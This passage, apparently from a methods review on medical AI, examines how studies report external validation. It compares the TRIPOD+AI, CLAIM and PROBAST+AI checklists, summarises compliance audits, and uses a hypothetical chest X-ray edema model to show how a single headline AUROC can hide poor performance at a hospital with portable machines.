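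## Reporting results so that the gap can be seen

A hospital can use other hospitals' results only if researchers publish them in enough detail, and often they don't. Kelly and colleagues found 109 radiology studies that included a test at another institution, and in 32 of them readers could not compare the internal and external results directly. Readers learn even less from a description of a model as "externally validated". Collins and colleagues consider it "unhelpful and arguably misleading" to call a model validated just because someone has done a validation study.

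"External validation" also has several meanings. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a test on any participants whose data the developers did not use, so the data may come from the same hospital. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) discourages the word "validation" and prefers "external testing", meaning a test on a completely external dataset, such as one from another institution. Readers therefore need to know where the test data came from, whatever the test is called.

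### What the guidelines require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report when they develop or test a prediction model. CLAIM, a reporting checklist for medical imaging studies, has 44 items. PROBAST+AI is instead a set of questions that reviewers use to judge whether a result is likely to be biased and whether it applies to the patients they have in mind. Eighteen of its questions concern the testing of a model.

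The table lists what a reader needs to judge a robustness claim and the items that cover each point. A dash means no item covers that point.

| What a reader needs | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM | PROBAST+AI (testing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and dates of every dataset | 5a, 5b, 6a | 7, 8 | 1.1 (origin only) |
| Search for shared patients or images | – | 20, in part | 4.5, in part |
| How the external data differ | 16, 20c | 13, 33, 36 | Applicability ratings |
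| Internal and external results, same measure, with intervals | 23a, in part | 29, 37, 38 | – |
| Results for each hospital | 23b, "if examined" | 37, for each dataset | – |
| Results for patient subgroups | 23a | 37, 38 | – |
| Threshold, and the data used to set it | 15, development only | – | – |
| Calibration | 12e, as an example | 38, as an option | 4.7 |
| Any tuning on external data | 12f, 24 | 26, in part | 4.5, in part |
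| Controlled changes | – | – | – |
| Every test that failed | – | – | – |

The most surprising omission in TRIPOD+AI is that a team testing someone else's model doesn't have to state the operating threshold. Item 15 requires authors to explain how they chose it, but only when they develop a model. A badly placed threshold can make a model with a good AUROC useless. Authors should report the threshold's value, the data they used to choose it, and whether they chose it before seeing any external results.

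TRIPOD+AI does not require results for each hospital, because it is meant to make authors report what they did, not to prescribe how they test a model. Authors who pool data from five hospitals and never analyze them separately therefore comply. CLAIM is stricter. Item 37 covers performance on every dataset, and item 38 requires authors to identify the patient groups in which the model worked best and worst. But if the five hospitals' films form a single dataset, one pooled result may still be enough.

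Item 30 of CLAIM, "Robustness or sensitivity analysis", covers "various assumptions or initial conditions". This could mean the random seed rather than new scanners or patients, so an author could tick the item without having tested the model under any distribution shift.

The items on overlap are also too narrow. Item 20 of CLAIM is meant to keep a patient's images from appearing in more than one part of the data, and question 4.5 of PROBAST+AI applies when researchers split a dataset. Neither clearly covers two public collections that contain the same images under different names, as happened with the brain-tumour data. Researchers should report how they searched for copies, how many they found and whether they removed them.

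None of the three documents requires a list of every external dataset a team tried. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers can repeat a random split until they get an acceptable result. Similarly, a team could test a model on ten public datasets and publish only the three best results. Items 18c and 18d of TRIPOD+AI, which cover the study's protocol and registration, offer the most useful protection because they let readers compare the planned tests with the published ones. However, authors can satisfy both items by stating that they had no protocol and did not register the study, which at least warns readers.

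Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) provide a newer guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, notes that the AI items have made the STARD-AI checklist longer, which may discourage authors from using it, and that the checklist lacks detailed instructions. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* cautions that the various guidelines have different purposes and are not interchangeable. A team testing a diagnostic model on scans from new hospitals may well need more than one.

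### Similarity and size of the external dataset

An external result is easier to interpret if the paper also reports how similar the new data are to the training data. *The Importance of Being External* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this, called meta-validation because it assesses the external validation itself. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) describes the accompanying diagram, which relates a model's ranking performance, calibration and clinical usefulness on each external dataset to that dataset's size and its similarity to the training data.

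Suppose three models each have an external AUROC of 0.85. Researchers tested the first on 5,000 patients who were almost indistinguishable from the training patients, so the result mainly shows that the model works on more patients of the same kind. They tested the second on 5,000 clearly different patients, which is better evidence that it will cope with a new hospital. They tested the third on patients who were just as different, but there were only 60 of them, of whom 12 had the disease. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.99, so the model could be mediocre or excellent. Readers can't distinguish these results unless the report also gives each test set's size and its similarity to the training patients.

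The membership AUROC of Debray and colleagues could measure similarity, where 0.5 means the two groups of patients are indistinguishable. But it can't show whether the differences matter, so authors should also list the main differences in patients, equipment and labels.

Marconi and Cabitza suggest that a model can count as externally valid and robust if its performance stays stable between internal and external data, as judged by a hypothesis test or confidence intervals. A hypothesis test is a poor choice because a model passes more easily when the study is small. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on 30 external films, the fall is not statistically significant, and the model would count as stable. A better approach would be to set a limit for the fall in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the fall to stay within it, as in the controlled-shift tests.

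### How often authors comply

Recent audits show that papers usually report how well a model ranks patients but often omit other information a hospital would need before using it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. An AUROC or its equivalent was available for 64, but only 38 reported calibration and only three evaluated a model prospectively. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reviewed 28 studies of cancer patients. All of them adequately reported their background and objectives, but only five (18%) dealt with differences in model parameters or performance between settings.

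Abstracts are worse, and many readers read nothing else. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, on joint replacement, cites an audit by Singh and colleagues that checked abstracts against four TRIPOD+AI criteria. No abstract met all four. Almost all named the performance measure, but fewer than one in five gave a result with a confidence interval, and this share did not increase between the two 18-month periods studied.

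An overall compliance score can hide the most important omissions. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* found that studies of AI that detects inflammation around dental implants met 73.3% of CLAIM items on average. Yet none tested a model on external data or described the patients in each part of the dataset. They scored well by reporting details such as the model's architecture and funding source. Tejani and colleagues note that CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system.

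Scores are also hard to compare between groups of studies. Machine learning studies of COVID-19 met 28% of TRIPOD+AI items on average, while studies using conventional statistics met 38% of the items in the older TRIPOD checklist (*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*). Both figures are low, but the ten-point difference may partly reflect the different checklists. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system that should make comparisons between fields fairer.

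Many studies have no external result to report. Marconi and Cabitza found that only 3.7% of machine learning articles published in nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 mentioned external validation. Their keyword search covered titles, abstracts and keyword lists, so it would have missed tests described only in the main text. Kelly and colleagues used full articles in their radiology review and found a share of about 20%. Interest is growing, as 232 of the 239 articles Marconi and Cabitza found came from the last five years of the period.

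In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues say leading journals should require external validation on large independent datasets, along with robustness analyses and reports of calibration and uncertainty. Collins and colleagues, by contrast, consider it outdated to demand an external dataset for every new model published. A journal could reconcile the two positions by accepting a new model without external validation if its developers claim only that it works at the source hospital, and requiring detailed external results from anyone who calls a model robust.

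### One model described in two ways

A short description of a model's results can leave out a lot. Suppose a company sells a model that detects edema on chest X-rays and describes it in a brochure as "externally validated, AUROC 0.91". The internal AUROC was 0.94. A hospital group that wants to use the model on portable X-ray machines would conclude that its AUROC would drop by only 0.03 at new hospitals.

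The next table shows the full results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The developers chose the threshold of 0.40 on separate films from the home hospital before looking at any external data. They searched for copies and shared patients and found none.

| | Home (internal test) | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | University | University | University | District |
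| X-ray machines | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Portable |
| Dates of films | 2021–2023 | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Films (with edema) | 1,000 (200) | 2,400 (480) | 1,200 (240) | 400 (100) |
| Membership AUROC | – | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| AUROC | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.76 (0.70–0.82) |
| Sensitivity at 0.40 | 88% (83–92) | 86% (83–89) | 85% (80–89) | 54% (44–63) |
| Specificity at 0.40 | 85% (82–87) | 85% (83–87) | 84% (82–86) | 82% (77–86) |
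| Average predicted risk | 20% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Films that showed edema | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% |

The 0.91 in the brochure is the average of the three external AUROCs, weighted by the number of films. Hospitals A and B supplied 90% of those films, and both resemble the home hospital. At hospital C, the only one with portable machines, the model missed 46 of the 100 films with edema.

The developers had also altered the 200 home films with edema to imitate portable films. They decided beforehand that the model would pass only if the whole interval for the drop in sensitivity stayed below five percentage points.

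| Controlled change | Edema detected before | Edema detected after | Fall in sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness typical of portable films | 176 of 200 | 174 of 200 | 1 point (−2 to 4) | Passed |
| Motion blur typical of portable films | 176 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 18 points (12 to 24) | Failed |

The hospital group should now decide not to use this version on portable films. Lowering the threshold would not make it usable, because with an AUROC of 0.76, a threshold low enough to detect 85 of the 100 films with edema at hospital C would also flag about half of the films without edema. The predicted risks are not safe to use either, because they average 17% when 25% of films show edema.

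The full table is more encouraging than the brochure for a university hospital with fixed machines. At two such hospitals, the model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 and its threshold worked. Those results would justify a silent run at another such hospital.

The blur test suggests that portable machines probably contributed to the failure, but the tables do not prove that they caused it, because hospital C also has different patients and more recent films. The developers could test this by comparing portable and fixed films from the same hospital.

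The brochure could be accurate without being much longer. It could read: "AUROC 0.92 to 0.93 at two university hospitals with fixed machines, and 0.76 at a district hospital with portable machines, where the model detected edema in 54 of the 100 films that showed it." If the developers later chose a new threshold using hospital C's films, they would have to say so and test it on other films. Items 12f and 24 of TRIPOD+AI cover this kind of update.

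Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues recommend checking calibration near the threshold, where an error is most likely to change a decision, because an average over all films can hide errors there. They also recommend calculating results for several plausible disease frequencies, so that hospitals where the disease is less common can see how many alarms would be false.

### What fuller reporting costs

Length is the easiest drawback to reduce. TRIPOD+AI has 52 items, counting lettered parts, and a table for every hospital and subgroup could take up too much of an article. Authors may put details in a supplement or refer to a public protocol. The abstract and main text should still include the result from the hospital where the model performed worst, since readers are most likely to miss it in a supplement.

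Privacy limits how finely authors can divide their results. If a table shows that one named hospital had two patients over 90 with a rare disease, someone might recognise them. An AUROC based on hundreds of films carries much less risk. Authors can merge very small groups and replace a hospital's name with its type, region and equipment, which is the information a reader at another hospital needs. They could also give approved researchers each film's score, label and hospital without the image. The researchers could then try different thresholds or look for groups of patients on whom the model fails but whom a table of predefined subgroups may miss.

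Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving results out, because a company can publish sensitivity at each hospital while keeping its code and parameters secret. Item 22 of TRIPOD+AI concerns the model itself, and authors can comply even if they state that access is restricted because the model is proprietary. A company may worry more that competitors will quote its worst result, which is a reason for buyers and regulators to demand the same table of hospital results from every company.

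Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators use PROBAST+AI when they review software that makes medical predictions. They expect a common standard to encourage manufacturers to publish their studies. Hospitals can already require the full table, including the threshold, the dates and any failed tests, before buying the software.

Results for small subgroups are the hardest to report. If five patients with a rare lung disease have edema and a model detects it in four, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%. Leaving the group out would hide that the model is almost untested on such patients, and reporting only the 80% would make the estimate look more precise than it is. Authors should give the count and the interval, and say that there are too few patients to judge the model's sensitivity in this group.

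Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms, as repeated shift tests do. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Authors can limit this by naming a few important subgroups before the test and labelling any others as exploratory. A poor result in an exploratory subgroup is a reason to collect more cases from those patients before relying on the model for them.
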